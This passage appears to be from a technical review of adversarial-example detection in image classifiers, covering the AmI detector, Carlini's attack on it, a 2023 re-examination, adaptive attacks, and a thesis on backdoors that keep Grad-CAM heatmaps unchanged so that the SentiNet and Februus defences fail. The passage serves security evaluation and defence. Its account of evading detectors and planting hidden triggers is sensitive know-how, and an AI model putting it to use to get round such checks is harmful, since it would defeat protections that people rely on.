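where $\min$ is the smallest activation, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in the layer, $\epsilon$ is 1.15 and $\beta$ is 60. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the alpha-beta rule.) The formula multiplies each witness by a factor between 1.15 and 2.15, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the factor rise faster. For a witness five standard deviations above the minimum, the factor is 1.23 with $\beta$ = 60 and 1.78 with $\beta$ = 5. AmI also shrinks any other neuron whose activation is above the witnesses' mean, and shrinks the largest ones most.

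Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected an average of 94% of adversarial images across seven kinds of attack, with 100 images for each. It wrongly flagged 9.91% of unaltered images and 8.97% of 1,000 photographs from a separate collection. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector that coarsens an image and checks whether the prediction changes, detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23.32%.

They also left out the witnesses for one feature at a time. Detection hardly changed, which they took as a sign of robustness. But false positives rose to between 18% and 27%, so the choice of witnesses matters a good deal for ordinary users.

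AmI's witnesses are the same for every image and don't form a chain, so they aren't a relevance path. But AmI and the path detectors rely on the same assumption, that a prediction on a clean image depends on certain internal neurons and an attack has to work through others. If an attacker can find images that violate this assumption for AmI, a path detector may have the same weakness.

### An attack that ignored the detector

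The abstract of Carlini's (2019) *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* is the single word "No." AmI detected 0% of his adversarial images, which was lower than its false-positive rate. He changed each pixel by at most 0.01, about a third of the limit in most earlier work. Tao and colleagues had given him the 0.01 limit privately, since their paper didn't say which attacks AmI was supposed to withstand.

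Carlini's attack took only the original network into account, not AmI. He chose it to show that the detector fails even against a weak attack. He expected an attack tailored to AmI to be much more efficient, but he didn't build one.

The 94% and the 0% are compatible, because they measure different things. Tao and colleagues counted how many individual images AmI caught. Carlini counted an attack as successful if any attempt got past the detector, and the median number of attempts was 25. If a detector catches each attempt independently with probability $d$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

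$$1 - d^n$$

This reaches one half at 25 attempts if $d$ is about 0.97. AmI may therefore have detected nearly all individual attempts and still failed to protect the network. Limiting the number of attempts helps only if the attacker can't test them privately on a copy of the detector. Carlini didn't repeat Tao and colleagues' experiment exactly, because he accepted any wrong identity, while they had used the Carlini–Wagner attack only with a chosen target.

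### The re-examination

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) objected in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* that Carlini had counted only missed detections. This objection is weak because a security test is meant to find out whether misses are possible. More usefully, they found that they couldn't reproduce AmI's published results with its published settings. Ma and Ye developed this finding further in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (March 2025).

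The table compares detection rates from the original paper with those from the re-run. The patch and glasses attacks each have two rows because Tao and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the target identity.

| Attack | Reported in 2018 | Re-run with β = 60 | β that matches the 2018 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
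| Printed glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Printed glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM (many small steps) | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye conclude that the high accuracy came from adjusting $\beta$. If so, the published figures overstate what AmI can do in practice, because a defender doesn't know which attack is coming and so can't choose $\beta$ to suit it.

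The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the table suggests. It isn't surprising that some value of $\beta$ reproduces each figure when one can adjust $\beta$ separately for every attack. The original paper also tested AmI with only the weakening step, which doesn't involve $\beta$, and reported that it caught 94% and 97% of the patch images. A different $\beta$ is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop to 19% and 40%. Something else in the software or the network probably differed too.

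Ma and Ye then used Carlini's code to generate 6,705 images and ran AmI with two values of $\beta$. They counted an image as adversarial only if it actually fooled the original network:

| Original network | Second copy | Result | β = 60 | β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Agrees | Correctly passed | 4,241 | 437 |
| Correct | Disagrees | False alarm | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Correct | Detected | 4 | 0 |
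| Wrong | Same wrong person | Missed | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Another wrong person | Detected | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

They report that AmI reaches a detection rate of 100% with $\beta$ = 5, based on the three images it had missed with $\beta$ = 60. In the larger run, it also caught all 1,320 images that fooled the network, but it flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that didn't fool it, or about 92%. At this setting the second copy disagrees with the original on almost everything, so AmI would be useless as a detector. The two columns also cover different numbers of images, and the original network's mistakes can't depend on $\beta$, so they don't give a clean comparison of the settings.

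Results also varied with the operating system and the software library. AmI detected none of four adversarial images on Linux with the Caffe library, two of four on a Mac with PyTorch, and two of three on Windows with PyTorch. These samples are tiny. Ma and Ye also note that the Caffe and PyTorch versions of the face network differ in accuracy, so the variation may come from the network rather than the computer.

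They ask that future evaluations count both missed attacks and false positives, check that a detector works across settings and computing environments, and consider whether it is practical to use. They also want a systematic way to choose $\beta$. They are wrong that the original evaluation overlooked false positives, since Tao and colleagues reported them for two collections of photographs. Their criteria are sensible but don't include testing against an attacker who knows about the detector.

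### Testing against an informed attacker

Security researchers treat adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the detector, as the standard of proof because ordinary attacks aren't designed to avoid it. An ordinary attack searches only for an image that fools the classifier. If these images usually also produce unusual internal activations, a detector can learn to recognise them, and its AUROC will be high. That result doesn't rule out images that fool the classifier without producing unusual activations, and an attacker needs to find only one.

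Carlini advised researchers to find out why an attack fails before calling a defence effective. An attack may fail because no suitable image exists within the permitted change, or because the search was badly set up or stopped too early. A table of detection rates does not distinguish between these causes. He also warned against relying on tests like his own, in which the attacker ignores the defence, because they can prove that a detector is weak but give little evidence that it is strong.

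Few path detectors have been through more than this. Ptolemy did face informed attackers, but the 2025 comparison of path detectors included none.

A defender can reply that a detector may be useful even if it is beatable. An image that must fool the classifier and also get past the detector may need a larger change, which people could notice, or much more computation. Whether it does depends on the detector. This can be measured by letting informed attackers work against the classifier with and without the detector, then comparing the smallest successful change, the computing time and the number of attempts. The comparison is reliable only if giving the attackers more time no longer improves their results. Otherwise, the detector may seem harder to beat than it is because the attack was poor.

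Carlini's results suggest that the AmI detector made attacks take more attempts, while the permitted change stayed very small. Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), studied attackers who want to control both a network's prediction and the heatmap that explains it. The experiments used Grad-CAM maps and a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with no detector. Attackers could reduce the network's accuracy to zero while leaving the maps almost unchanged, with an average squared difference of 0.001. When they tried to change the maps as much as possible, the difference was about 0.34.

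Attackers who wanted a particular false map as well as a wrong class did not need a higher limit on the change to each pixel, but they did need more computation. Their search took at least 200 steps to converge, although the prediction changed much sooner. So in this case the reply is right about computation but wrong about the size of the change. It might be harder to evade a detector that examines many hidden layers than to forge a single heatmap, but that would have to be tested separately.

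### When the explanation itself is false

Some defences rely on explanations being trustworthy and check them for signs of an attack. Noppel's thesis shows that this is unsafe, because an attacker can manipulate explanations by changing either the input or the network. The attacks that changed inputs worked when the attacker had access to the trained network, but the altered images generally did not work on other networks.

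In the attacks that changed the network, a trigger switched the prediction while the heatmap stayed close to that of the clean image. These attacks worked on heatmaps from simple gradients, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which combines relevance propagation with maps of a layer's activations. The trigger produced the attacker's class in at least 99.8% of images, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most one percentage point.

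Noppel tried these backdoors against two defences that rely on Grad-CAM. SentiNet cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights and checks whether it changes the network's predictions on other images. Februus removes the highlighted region and fills the gap with plausible content. Both work well against an ordinary backdoor, because Grad-CAM highlights the trigger.

| Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor that preserves the map |
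| --- | --- | --- |
| SentiNet: accuracy in separating triggered from clean images (chance is 50%) | 99–100% | 56–65% |
| Februus: how often the trigger still works after cleaning | 6.3% | 99.9–100% |

These defences use pixel maps, and the thesis didn't test whether an attacker who controls the network can also forge a path through its hidden neurons.

*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* proposes a way to defend against this kind of backdoor without retraining the network. The paper found that planting the backdoor altered the learned values that batch normalisation uses to rescale each channel. The defence replaces these values, when the network is in use, with a rescaling computed from the current images. The paper reports that this reduced the attacks' success rate by about 99% and the error in the explanations by 91%.

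The defence worked less well with simple gradients. In one test on traffic signs, the trigger still worked 57% of the time and the network classified only 25% of the triggered images correctly. In the paper's own experiments, backdoors planted without changing batch normalisation's learned values also remained effective, so the main results may not hold against an attacker who anticipates the defence.

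Noppel tested adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training set so that the network learns to resist them. It raised accuracy under attack from zero to at least 25% and almost completely prevented attackers from producing a chosen false map, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by roughly 5 to 21 percentage points. A version that also trained on attacks against explanations took up to six times as long and added little or no benefit. Noppel does not know why ordinary adversarial training protects explanations so well, and concludes that defences should not yet rely on explanation methods.
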